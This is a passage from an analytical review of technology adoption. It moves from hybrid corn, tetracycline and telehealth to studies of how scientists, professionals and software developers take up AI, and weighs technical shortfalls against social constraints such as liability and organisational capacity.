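The shortfall also had economic and political causes. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn, where they expected the highest sales. Griliches had trouble proving this because corn density falls fairly evenly with distance from the Corn Belt, so a seed that spread from neighbour to neighbour would produce nearly the same map. He pointed to some places where the two explanations differ. Breeders made the crucial invention in Connecticut, but the commercial business took off in the Midwest. A district in south-eastern Pennsylvania with unusually dense corn started before any of its neighbours. In one part of Florida, the early start had more to do with a single breeder at the state research station. Some states also imposed a social constraint by using their police powers to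 keep large outside seed companies away from local ones.

Griliches tried to explain the slopes with two measures of what a farmer stood to gain, the corn acreage of the average farm and the average yield before hybrids arrived. If hybrids add 20% everywhere, a farmer who gets 50 bushels an acre gains ten, and one who gets 20 gains four. In one version of his analysis, the two measures accounted for 69% of the variation in slope between districts. By its estimates, a district with twice the acreage per farm and twice the old yield would have switched about twice as fast. The same measures accounted for 71% of the variation in ceilings between states, but only 39% between districts, even with capital per farm added as a third measure.

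Griliches also tested a social explanation by adding an official index of rural living standards for each state. Once he accounted for acreage and yield, the index's effect was indistinguishable from zero. He concluded that sociological factors affect which farmers adopt first but tend to "cancel themselves out" in long-run comparisons of whole regions.

Griliches's data were weaker than his results suggest. About 70% of the farmers who received the official questionnaire did not answer it, and officials who doubted the figures had instructions to adjust them with a growth curve. These adjustments may partly explain why the logistic curves fit well, although Griliches read the officials' correspondence and thought the effect small. A more serious problem is that his three sources on how much better hybrids yielded showed no relation to each other where he checked them. He assumed a constant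 percentage gain instead, so one of his two main indicators of profitability measures how good the land already was.

Living standards are hard to test as an explanation because good land and prosperous farmers tend to go together. Griliches admitted that he could hardly distinguish slow acceptance of hybrid corn in a "poor corn area" from slow acceptance by "poor people". His best answer was that acceptance was also slow on the western edge of the Corn Belt, such as in western Kansas and the Dakotas, where farmers were not especially poor but the land was dry and yields were unreliable. This makes it hard to attribute all slow acceptance to poverty, but the evidence comes from a few places and can't show how much poverty mattered in the South.

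Economic explanations also did badly in one of Griliches's own tests. He tried to predict yearly changes in the use of hybrid seed in Kansas from changes in corn and seed prices and in the advantage of hybrids. The upward trend was so strong that these variables added nothing significant. He put the return on the extra cost of seed in Kansas at between 300% and 1,000%. A gain that large cannot by itself explain why any farmers waited. Griliches answered that farmers doubted the claims at first, and that they noticed large gains sooner than small ones because large gains are easier to see. This economic argument depends a good deal on what Rogers called observability.

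### The dispute over profit and persuasion

Both studies were well suited to finding the kind of cause they found. In Scranton and Grand Junction, the gain from the seed was much the same for every acre, but the farmers differed. The study of 31 states covered places where the gain varied widely, and its averages hid differences between individual farmers. Neither Griliches nor the sociologists refuted the other, because the sociologists studied who in a community adopts first and Griliches studied which regions adopt fastest.

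In 1959 the sociologists Brandner and Straus reported that Kansas farmers had taken up hybrid sorghum faster where they already knew hybrid corn, and argued that familiarity mattered more than profit. Two years later Havens and Rogers made a similar case for the influence of farmers on each other. Griliches replied to both in the sociologists' own journal, *Rural Sociology*, with "Congruence versus Profitability: A False Dichotomy" (1960) and "Profitability versus Interaction: Another False Dichotomy" (1962). As their titles indicate, he rejected the choice between profit and either social explanation. Both replies are listed in Diamond (2004), *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*.

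The position is sensible up to a point. A farmer who has grown hybrid corn needs less time to understand hybrid sorghum and is less likely to make a costly mistake, so familiarity makes the new seed more profitable for him. But Griliches had already joked in his dissertation that with some ingenuity he could turn 90% of the sociological variables into economic ones. If an economist may count any doubt, habit or friendship as a cost, no evidence can count against the economic explanation. It is testable only if the economist says in advance which costs matter and measures them separately.

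Neither side seems to have clearly won the dispute. *Adoption of agricultural technology*, a history of the debate, reports that economists and sociologists came to agree that many factors affect adoption, that these vary from farm to farm, and that nobody understands them very well. In *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, Robert Dixon (1980) used newer data and better methods to reassess how far profitability explains the differences between states. The newer data were useful because some adoption ceilings had changed. Griliches had expected this, since better hybrids could make the seed worth buying on land where it had not been before.

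The economic historian Richard Sutch (2008) raises a more damaging objection in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*. He argues that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in 1936, whereas Griliches had taken its early superiority as settled. Sutch attributes early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. Henry Wallace, who ran the department, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Sutch thinks the droughts of the mid-1930s then brought in later adopters.

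If Sutch is right, some Iowa farmers were persuaded to switch to hybrid corn before it was profitable. Field trials could easily have exaggerated its advantage. Griliches noted that corn in the official Iowa trials yielded around 80 bushels an acre when the state's farms averaged about 40. He could not say how far the results applied to an ordinary farm, which was what farmers needed to know. Sutch's argument concerns only the early years, though, and by 1960 hybrids covered about 96% of American corn land. A government campaign might start such a change, but it is hard to believe that one could have kept farmers buying seed every year for decades if the seed was unprofitable.

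### Doctors and tetracycline

Tetracycline, an antibiotic, went on sale in the United States in late 1953. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how it spread among 125 doctors in four Illinois towns. The drug company Pfizer funded the study, and the sociologists reported the results in a 1957 article and in the book *Medical Innovation* (1966). They improved on the corn study by searching pharmacists' files for each doctor's first prescription, instead of asking doctors to remember when they had started prescribing the drug.

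They also asked every doctor three questions: whom he turned to for advice, with whom he discussed cases, and which colleagues he saw socially. From the answers they could draw a map of who knew whom. Doctors whom many colleagues named tended to adopt early. Coleman and his colleagues compared the curves of well-connected and isolated doctors with two simple equations, where y is the share that has adopted:

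- Isolated doctors: dy/dt = k(1 − y). In each month a fixed share of the remaining doctors adopts, whatever the others do.
- Connected doctors: dy/dt = ky(1 − y). The rate also depends on how many have adopted already, so adoption speeds up before it slows down.

Almost nine in ten of the doctors were prescribing the drug within about a year and a half. The observed adoption curves resembled these patterns well enough that the study became the standard demonstration of social contagion, in which one person's adoption makes another's more likely. Bass later put both processes into a single equation.

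Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reexamined the spread of tetracycline in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001). They first asked why doctors should have needed each other's advice about the drug. It was closely related to antibiotics that doctors had been prescribing for several years, so there was little uncertainty for colleagues to resolve. But several companies were selling it and promoting it aggressively.

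Measures of contagion can mistake the effect of advertising for the influence of friends. Suppose a doctor starts prescribing a new drug in the sixth month. By then more of his friends have adopted it than in the first month, and he has also seen more advertisements for it. A researcher who records only the friends will attribute the effect of both to the friends. Van den Bulte and Lilien measured how much advertising for the drug had appeared in the medical journals of the time. They then estimated each doctor's chance of adopting in each month, and the contagion effect they found with contagion alone disappeared when they included advertising.

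The reanalysis is persuasive because it uses the same doctors and prescriptions and changes only what goes into the calculation. But its measure of journal advertising varied by month and not by doctor, so it could not show which doctors had seen the advertisements. Salesmen's visits were not recorded, and a weak contagion effect could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 125 doctors. It is therefore safer to conclude that the original data do not demonstrate contagion than that the doctors had no influence on each other.

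Van den Bulte himself later found contagion among doctors, in a study with Raghuram Iyengar and Thomas Valente (2011) of a new drug for a chronic and potentially dangerous infection. Contagion through professional contacts remained after they accounted for company salesmen's visits to each doctor. The difference from tetracycline fits Rogers's account of uncertainty, in which people rely on their peers when they can't easily judge the result for themselves. Two drugs are too few to confirm that, but they suggest that contagion may depend on how hard a drug's results are to judge, which researchers could test with other drugs.

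The tetracycline case shows that a social explanation can fail a test even when it comes from a careful study that researchers cited for decades. But the case gives little support to technological determinism. The doctors were all choosing the same drug, so the study can't show how much its quality mattered, and the companies' sales effort, rather than technical progress, replaced contagion as the explanation.

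### Video appointments in 2020

Telehealth, meaning medical care by video or telephone, comes closer to a case in which use rose suddenly while the technology stayed the same. Before 2020, Medicare usually paid for video appointments only for rural patients, who normally still had to take the call at a clinic or hospital. A doctor also generally needed a licence in the patient's state. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the government began paying for home appointments anywhere in the country, at the same rate as ordinary visits. Many states relaxed their licensing rules at about the same time.

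The research office of the US Department of Health and Human Services counted about 840,000 Medicare telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, a 63-fold rise. In primary care, telehealth went from 0.1% of Medicare visits in February 2020 to 43.5% in April. Patients were cancelling in-person appointments at the time, which inflated the April share, but the rise was very large on either measure.

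Video software and telephones were practically the same in April as in February, so inadequate equipment cannot have been the main reason Medicare patients had avoided video appointments before then. A forecast based on the trend in video call quality would not have predicted that spring's rise.

It is much harder to say how much of the rise was due to the rules. Patients were afraid of catching the virus in a waiting room, and many clinics had stopped routine in-person visits. The fear and the new rules arrived in the same weeks, so their effects cannot be separated in the figures for spring 2020.

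Later years help separate the effects of fear and payment rules, because fear of infection faded while the main new payment rules stayed in force. KFF, an American health research organisation, calculated that about 47% of people in traditional Medicare used telehealth in the second quarter of 2020, but only about 13% in the last quarter of 2023. If the old rules had been the only obstacle, use should have stayed near its peak, so most of the peak evidently depended on the pandemic. But 13% in one quarter is still far more than before 2020, when well under 1% used telehealth in a whole year.

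The remaining difference probably includes some lasting effects of the pandemic as well as the effect of the rules. By 2023 clinics had bought cameras and rearranged their schedules, and patients in their eighties had learned to join a video call. Many would not have made these complementary investments without an emergency, and the investments would have made telehealth easier to use even under stricter rules.

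Comparing different kinds of doctor also shows a technical shortfall. In 2020 telehealth made up about a third of Medicare visits to mental health specialists, 8% of visits to primary care doctors and 3% of visits to other specialists. All of them faced the same pandemic and nearly the same payment rules. A psychiatrist works largely by talking, but a surgeon can't press on a patient's abdomen through a screen. Other differences, such as how easily a practice could change its schedule, may explain some of the gap, but the order is what one would expect if the limits of video mattered.

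The relaxed payment rules lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress restored them about six weeks later. This accidentally tested the effect of withdrawing the rules. No outbreak was changing demand at the time, so a fall in visits during the lapse would be better evidence about the rules than the rise of 2020. However, many doctors continued the visits in the hope that the government would pay them later, as it eventually agreed to do, so a permanent change might have a larger effect.

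### Scientists who take up AI

For AI, the largest test of this kind covers its use as a research method before ChatGPT. In *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023) searched a database of more than 230 million scientific articles for scientists outside computer science who published their first article using AI between 2012 and 2020. They counted an article as using AI if its title or abstract contained one of 47 technical terms.

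They then paired 23,918 of these adopters with scientists who had not used AI. Both members of a pair had published their first article in the same field and the same year. In the year when the adopter first published with AI, the other published an article in the same field without it. Although AI improved greatly between 2012 and 2020, this pairing holds the technology roughly fixed, because a biologist who first published with AI in 2016 is compared only with a biologist who published without it that year and could have used the same methods.

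Past collaborators predicted adoption better than personal or institutional characteristics did. Before the year of adoption, the adopters had worked with an average of 14.6 people who had already published with AI, compared with 9.3 for their counterparts. They had also worked with more people who had published in computer science, 27.8 compared with 21.1. With other factors held constant, the estimates imply that scientists with twice as many AI-experienced collaborators had about 70% higher odds of adoption. The odds were about 80% higher for scientists at institutions that specialised in AI.

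About 74% of adopters and 71% of non-adopters worked at an institution with a high-performance computing centre. Once the analysis included the other factors, working at one had no clear effect on adoption, except in chemistry and medicine. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that scientists can often use a model that someone else has already trained, which takes much less computing power.

They attribute the importance of contacts to what they call "about-knowledge". A biologist can use a neural network without knowing how it works, but needs to know roughly what sort of problem it can solve, and may learn that by talking to someone who has tried it. Researchers who collaborated with newcomers to science were also more likely to adopt the technology, which suggests that junior researchers may teach senior ones.

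Bianchini and colleagues state that their results are correlations. A biologist who already plans to use AI to analyse thousands of microscope images may seek out computer scientists, so the plan may come before the contacts. Pairing scientists by field does not remove this problem, because two biologists may have had different technical reasons for using AI. Within biology in 2016, it was much more useful for classifying images than for watching birds in a forest. The analysis accounts for how close a scientist's earlier topics were to AI, which only partly solves the problem.

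A 2023 *Nature* survey, cited by Bianchini and colleagues, raises the same doubt. Among researchers who had tried AI, the most common reason given for not using it more was a lack of skills. Those who had never tried it mostly said it wasn't useful for their work. Their answers don't show whether they were right, which would make the cause a technical shortfall, or lacked the about-knowledge to see what AI could do.

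Only about half of the adopters in the study used AI again in a later article. Scientists who had more AI-experienced co-authors on their first AI article were more likely to continue, but those with more computer scientists among their co-authors were slightly less likely to. Bianchini and colleagues think some of these scientists depended on their partners' skills and never acquired their own. Greenhalgh found a similar pattern in health care, where getting people to start using a device was often easier than getting them to keep using it.

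Most research since then has measured how much scientists use AI and how it affects their careers, rather than why they take it up. Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many articles as those who do not. This does not establish whether AI use or higher output came first, since people with many projects and collaborators also have more opportunities to try new methods.

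Language models have also changed what a scientist needs to start using AI. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became common in abstracts after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were processed with a language model. Scientists can instruct these models in ordinary English and hardly need a contact in computer science, so the models could spread much faster than the methods of the 2010s. But polishing an abstract is a far smaller step than building an analysis around AI, so this comparison can't show that contacts have stopped mattering for research methods. The rapid uptake is at least consistent with Aschenbrenner's argument that better technology reduces the work of adopting it.

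### The tests compared

| Test | Held roughly fixed | What varied | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in two Iowa communities (Ryan and Gross) | Seed, soil and prices | The farmers, their farm sizes and their contacts | Farmers with much the same seed on offer could differ by ten years; profit was barely tested |
| Hybrid corn across states (Griliches) | The general method of breeding | Local seed, yields and farm sizes | Late seed explained late starts, and likely profit went with faster switching; poor land and poor farmers were hard to separate |
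| Tetracycline (Coleman and colleagues; Van den Bulte and Lilien) | The drug | Doctors' contacts and monthly advertising | The evidence for contagion disappeared once the analysis included advertising |
| Telehealth in 2020 | Video and telephone technology | Payment and licensing rules, and fear of infection | Poor technology was not the main obstacle; rules and fear changed together |
| AI in science (Bianchini and colleagues) | Year, field and length of career | Collaborators and institutions | Contacts predicted adoption but may not have caused it |

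## What do practitioners report, and how much can their reports settle?

Practitioners mostly report that they use AI for drafting, searching and routine analysis, and hold back where mistakes would be serious or hard to spot. Their reports are good evidence of which obstacles exist and how they work, but weaker evidence of how much each obstacle reduces uptake, because most researchers have interviewed small groups of people who already used AI. People's stated reasons also don't show what they would do if the obstacle went away.

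### Costly mistakes and the work of checking

In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) asked why professionals choose to use AI tools or not. They interviewed 16 people in the United States for 45 to 60 minutes each between October 2023 and October 2024. Six participants worked in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Five of the 16 were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners.

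They sorted the answers into four factors. The first is the person's background, including professional experience and personal bias. The second is how the person sees the AI, for example whether it seems accurate. The third is how using it could harm that person through lawsuits, a damaged reputation or extra work. The fourth is how it might affect others, such as patients, clients and employers. These factors classify people's reasons but do not measure how much each matters, so the most useful results are the comparisons between professions.

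Participants in journalism, law and the public sector described using AI to find and organise documents, but those in medicine said that doctors seldom did. Journalists often write about subjects outside their expertise, and a mistake at the research stage might bring only a mild reprimand. Doctors already have tested tools such as risk scores, and some could not see what AI added. Participants in every field except law mentioned using AI to adapt messages to different audiences. One explanation was that lawyers see persuasion as their own craft. Only two participants came from law, and neither may have thought to mention this use, although a larger survey of the profession did not report it either.

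Checking AI output takes work even when a mistake would not lead to a court case. For *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) held workshops with 15 UX designers and researchers, who plan how people use apps and other digital products and who worked in the United States, Canada and South Korea. The workshops took place between May and July 2025 and lasted about two and a half hours. Fourteen of the participants also gave individual interviews.

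The designers wanted AI mainly to save time, but they struggled to say how much it saved. One said that AI made him "10 times better", but also that the tools needed constant checking, which added to his workload. Both statements could be true of different tasks, but nobody could use them to estimate the hours saved. Another designer relied on colleagues' impressions because a formal test was impractical. Employers often counted sign-ups or downloads, which measure how widely a tool is used but not whether it changes how anyone works.

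### Unable, unwilling and waiting for conditions

A person who wants to use AI may work for an organisation that cannot or will not adopt it. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI and technology leaders at charities, aid agencies and similar bodies between March and May 2025 for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*. Eleven worked on environmental issues, three in humanitarian aid and one in development.

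Ten of the 15 people described problems with data, such as records in incompatible formats. Nine raised ethical concerns, and nine mentioned dependence on outside companies. Eight described institutional inertia, and seven described a gap between using a chatbot every day and having the skills to run a reliable system. These figures count how many people mentioned each barrier, so they do not show which barrier reduced uptake most.

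Ali and colleagues' most useful distinction is between organisations that lack the capacity to use AI, those that deliberately reject a use, and those that accept it on certain conditions. One organisation could not attract AI engineers on the salaries it paid. A leader at another avoided AI in recruitment over concerns about bias and privacy. A third preferred Microsoft's Copilot because the organisation's data stayed in its existing Microsoft system.

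A survey of AI use in recruitment would count both an organisation that could not afford a system and one that refused it as non-users, but a forecaster should expect them to behave differently. More money or an easier tool might persuade the first to adopt, while the second would want evidence that the system treated applicants fairly. Even inertia can have a reason, as several leaders said their organisations were more cautious about AI because earlier digital projects had failed to deliver what they promised.

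Some organisations push people to use AI. Among the designers, managers wanted higher productivity, while legal and compliance checks held up approval. One manager described having to push colleagues who objected to AI on ethical grounds. Use under such pressure counts as uptake, but it isn't evidence that the users found the technology helpful.

### Testing the machine before the job

People who introduce technology can report on decisions that its users never see. Amsterdam Airport Schiphol plans to automate all work on its airside, the secure area where aircraft move and ground crews work, by 2050. For *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of the department responsible. One of the researchers also spent one or two days a week there, so the team could also watch the work.

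The staff looked for suppliers and ran trials of machines such as driverless buses and baggage robots. They usually tested whether a machine could do the existing job before planning who would supervise it, how responsibilities would change and what would happen when it broke down. One explained that detailed planning with many experts would be wasted if the technology did not work.

That is a sensible way to limit the losses from a failed trial, but it means much of the evidence about social constraints comes late in the project. Some colleagues wanted to involve the operations department earlier, and two thought reorganising the existing process might sometimes be simpler. With the buses, the aim was "a one-on-one replacement" of the manual operation. American mill owners did something similar when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts.

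The trials also show how hard it is to classify an obstacle. A driverless vehicle could drive in snow, but it stopped at roadside piles of snow that a human driver would have passed. Either a better vehicle or clearing the snow further from the road would solve this. After a driverless bus had run on one route for ten months, some people at the airport still did not consider it safe enough. A baggage robot worked but was sometimes slower than a person, and it met a backlash. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues did not interview the baggage handlers, so their study can't show whether the handlers objected to the robot's speed, the way the airport introduced it or the threat to their jobs.

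### Attitudes and institutions in a faculty survey

Atherton, Descamps and colleagues (2026), in *Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching*, found little sign that American university scientists use AI more when their institutions support it, as would be expected if institutions were the main obstacle. In autumn 2025 they sent a survey to the 572 members of a community of scientists who had won an award for both research and teaching. They received 116 responses and analysed the 90 that were complete enough. Of these 90 respondents, 70 used AI somewhere in their work and 20 did not use it.

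They combined nine questions into a score for "AI pedagogical orientation". A high score meant that a scientist was excited about AI, wanted to use it in teaching and thought students should learn it. Scientists who scored one unit higher had 5.0 times the odds of using AI in research, 4.3 times the odds in teaching and 2.8 times the odds in other work. The odds are the chance of using AI divided by the chance of not using it, so a scientist with a 50% chance of using AI in research has odds of 1. With a score one unit higher, the odds would be 5 and the chance about 83%.

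Of the 90, 58 said their institution had an AI strategy, but institutional initiatives were almost unrelated to the score and only weakly associated with use. This counts against the idea that universities are holding back scientists who are eager to use AI. Encouragement from a scientist's own department may matter more, since its correlation with the score was 0.47 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But enthusiasts may also be more likely to notice encouragement, or to work in departments that share their views.

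The main result is weaker than the odds suggest, because the score partly measures what it predicts. Several questions ask whether people want to use AI, are comfortable using it and have access to it, so a link between the score and use is unsurprising. Using AI may also have made people keener on it. The score did predict use in research, even though most of the questions were about teaching, so it measures more than classroom plans.

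The survey also asked about strategies and courses rather than bans. Professors who win awards have unusual freedom to choose their own tools, so the result can't be extended to nurses or bank clerks. Among British firms, by contrast, management practices were modestly associated with AI use, as an earlier section explained.

The most sceptical scientists gave reasons that had little to do with their institutions. One wrote, about how students learn, that "deep learning is inherently a slow process that cannot be done quickly". Like the Iowa farmer who refused chemical sprays, these scientists had a considered objection, which would be obscured by calling them something like "laggards".

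### Social constraint, technical shortfall or both?

One way to sort the reported barriers is by what would remove them. If only better or cheaper technology would help, the barrier is a technical shortfall or a matter of price. If new rules, money for reorganisation or a change in people's aims would be enough, it is a social constraint. Either kind of change would ease many barriers.

| Reported barrier | Source | What would remove it | Kind |
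|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives an offensive analogy in a health message | Yu and Talwalkar | A better model | Technical shortfall |
| Robot is slower than a baggage handler | Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues | A faster robot | Technical shortfall |
| Legal and compliance checks delay approval | Cha and colleagues | A quicker procedure | Social constraint |
| Records are scattered across incompatible systems | Ali and colleagues | Money and staff to combine them | Social constraint (missing complementary investment) |
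| Students may learn less if AI does the work | Atherton and colleagues | Different teaching, or evidence that learning does not suffer | Social constraint |
| Designers spend time checking and correcting results | Cha and colleagues | Fewer errors, or less strict standards | Mixture |
| Vehicle stops at snow beside the road | Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues | Better sensing, or wider clearing | Mixture |
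| The user is liable for errors | Yu and Talwalkar | Fewer errors, or a different allocation of liability | Mixture |

Critics of technological determinism often point to liability as a clear social constraint, since a law or a contract decides who pays. But a tool that never made a mistake would never lead to a claim. Suppose that a doctor is considering an AI tool that summarises patients' records. It pays her to use the tool if

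T > p₁L₁ − p₀L₀

where T is the value of the time saved per record, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a harmful error without and with the tool, and L₀ and L₁ are what such an error would cost her in each case. The right-hand side is the extra loss she can expect from using the tool.

Suppose the tool saves $8 worth of time. Without it, the doctor misses something serious in one record in 20,000, which costs her $200,000 in money, time and reputation. Her expected loss is therefore $10 per record. The table uses invented figures to show four situations she might face.

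| Situation | Error rate with the tool | Cost to her per error | Extra expected loss per record | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present tool, present rules | 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 | $10 | No |
| Tool as accurate as she is | 1 in 20,000 | $200,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Present tool, but the supplier bears half the cost | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Tool as accurate as she is, but courts treat AI errors twice as harshly | 1 in 20,000 | $400,000 | $10 | No |

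In the first situation, the doctor can truthfully say "I am liable for its errors", but either a better tool or a different rule would change her decision. In the last situation, the tool is as good as she is, but the way courts treat it keeps her from using it. She would say the same thing in both, so an interviewer would need to ask whether she would use the tool if it made no more mistakes than she does, and whether she would use the present one if the supplier paid for its errors.

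The participants in Yu and Talwalkar's interviews seem to have meant different things by liability. One from medicine did not want to take instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away", which is mainly an objection to who pays. Another wondered whether the doctor, the hospital or the company would be responsible, so the problem was partly uncertainty about the rule. A participant from law pointed out that a lawyer is still responsible to the client even if the supplier promises compensation. Such a promise can shift the financial loss to the supplier, but probably not the damage to the lawyer's reputation.

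Liability also does not explain why professions differ in their use of AI. Lawyers can face serious penalties if they miss a document or reveal a client's secrets, but participants said that lawyers used AI to search documents while doctors rarely did. Something else must differ, such as how easily the user can check the result. The maker of the diabetic eye program IDx-DR accepted responsibility for errors and uptake remained low, which also suggests that something other than liability limits use.

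### Who takes part, and what they leave out

Yu and Talwalkar contacted 58 people and interviewed 16. They recruited people with experience of AI in their field, which they warn may have made the sample more favourable to AI. Ali and colleagues interviewed leaders responsible for AI in their organisations. Samples like these are well suited to finding problems that only users meet, such as the work of checking. But the barriers users describe did not stop them from using AI, so finding out what stops people requires interviewing those who never started.

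Professionals have a stake in the answers they give. Cha and colleagues heard that content designers, who write the text in apps, feared for their jobs as companies adopted language models. Content designers therefore have a reason to say that AI writes badly, though they may be right. Companies that sell AI have the opposite interest. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the AI company Anthropic found a large gain in an internal study in which its own staff estimated their productivity. Anthropic staff also merged more code changes per day, but the review classes this as a measure of output volume, not productivity. Reports from people with a stake may still be true, but that stake is a reason to look for evidence beyond what they say.

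Some workers also hide their use of AI. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, accounting and software who used generative AI at least once a week. The interviews took place between December 2024 and January 2025. Some participants removed signs of AI from their work, such as the many comments that ChatGPT adds to code. Earlier researchers had explained such concealment by shame or a wish for status, but Xia and colleagues found that some workers also saw concealment as proof of professional skill. They cite a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which 53% of employees did not tell their employers that they used AI.

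A manager may sincerely report that nobody in the department uses AI and be wrong, because employees may hide their use. Hidden use also slows learning, since colleagues cannot copy a method they do not know about. In Rogers's terms, concealment lowers observability. An anonymous survey should find more of this use than a manager's account. In a workplace that praises enthusiastic users, however, people may claim to use AI more than they do.

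Reports about AI also go out of date unusually fast. One public health worker told Yu and Talwalkar that when she asked a model for vaccine analogies suited to different audiences, it suggested a football match for Latino readers and a bulletproof vest for Black readers. When she repeated the request later, the model no longer did this. Yu and Talwalkar published in August 2025, but their last interviews were in October 2024, so some of the faults they describe may have disappeared before publication.

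### What developers believed and what the clock showed

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared practitioners' beliefs about how AI affected their productivity with a direct measurement. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025. The researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task, so the tasks done with and without AI should have been about equally hard on average.

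The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown may therefore have been small, but the data do not fit a saving of 20%.

The trial's participants were skilled and were judging work they had just done, but they were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (Übellacker, 2025) concluded from interviews with seven AI implementation experts that first-hand experience of AI's limitations gives people more realistic expectations. That may be true of the kinds of mistake AI makes, because users see them. Time saved is harder to judge, because users never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. The trial is therefore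 strong evidence that self-reports of speed are unreliable, but it does not show that doctors misreport their fear of a lawsuit or that charities misreport the state of their records.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. They submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, so neither result alone shows a speed-up.

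METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the most likely to avoid the experiment. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One wrote of avoiding tasks that could take two hours with AI but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. Time measurements had also become less reliable because some developers now worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

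METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. Self-reports are hard to correct with a fixed discount, because the developers' estimates were far too high in METR's first trial, while the measured speedup was probably too low in the second.

The refusals are better evidence that these developers wanted AI than interview statements would be, because the developers turned down paid work. But the refusals don't show that AI made the developers faster. One former participant hesitated partly because "I really like using AI!", and people may keep a tool because it makes work more pleasant.

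### What knowledge workers expected in 2023

Researchers can also check old expectations against later events. *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports on three-hour workshops held in July 2023, one for each of seven fields: advertising, business communications, education, journalism, law, mental health and software development. The 54 participants worked in Columbus, New York and Oakland. Most of the researchers worked for Google, and the participants knew this.

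The participants generally expected to use AI as a tool for menial work, such as drafting routine text, with a person reviewing the results. They thought their industries already had suitable checks, such as senior lawyers reading juniors' work and programmers reviewing each other's code. One lawyer mentioned the rule that whoever signs a court document must vouch for it, and called a lawyer who had submitted invented cases "a national joke". Most did not expect AI to transform their industry, although they thought some entry-level jobs would disappear. A few disagreed, including a journalist who feared having to change careers.

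The expectation about menial work proved too modest for software. By early 2026, according to METR, developers were handing whole tasks to AI agents, sometimes several at once, and one agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a large site for sharing code. One of the designers interviewed by Cha and colleagues had submitted code to his company's product without knowing how to program. He still needed an engineer to review it, so the 2023 participants were right that a person would check the work.

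Practitioners were probably too confident that existing checks could absorb AI-written code. *Vibe Coding* describes records of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected by the software company Faros. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Nobody assigned AI to these teams at random, so other changes may explain part of the increase. The records still suggest that a review process designed for code written by people can become a bottleneck when AI writes much more of the code.

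Outside software, the expectation held up better, at least in 2025. Charity staff used AI to write first drafts, which they then adapted, and kept people in charge of work that directly affected vulnerable communities. The scientists in the faculty survey mostly used chatbots and virtual assistants. The fieldwork for these studies ended in 2025, so they cannot show whether this changed with 2026 models.

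The workshops asked about changes over the next one or two years, so comparing the forecasts with 2026 is slightly unfair. Even so, participants were good at predicting what depended on their own professions' rules, and less good at predicting what the technology would be able to do. One would expect this of people who know their jobs better than they know AI, but one set of workshops is too little to establish a pattern.

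### Three criteria for judging a critique

Sociologists often cite practitioners to show that a forecast has ignored social constraints. Such a critique should first make a claim that the evidence could contradict. Cha and colleagues argue that AI adoption is a process of negotiating values. This describes the workshops well, but it is consistent with rapid adoption, slow adoption and refusal. A testable claim would be that designers in banks will use fewer AI tools than designers in start-ups because banks have stricter compliance checks. Schiphol could test the complaint that its staff consider workers too late by involving operations staff from the start in some projects but not in others, and comparing how many of each reach everyday use.

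Second, the barrier must predict non-use. Testing this requires a sample of both users and non-users, which the faculty survey had and most of the interview studies lacked. If liability held back uptake, professionals who face more of it should use AI less for similar tasks, but the comparison between lawyers and doctors does not show this pattern. Barriers that affect everyone equally are an exception. A national law that forbids AI to prescribe drugs can't explain why one hospital uses AI more than another, though it may explain why no hospital lets AI prescribe. To test the effect of such a law, researchers have to compare countries, or the same country before and after the law changes.

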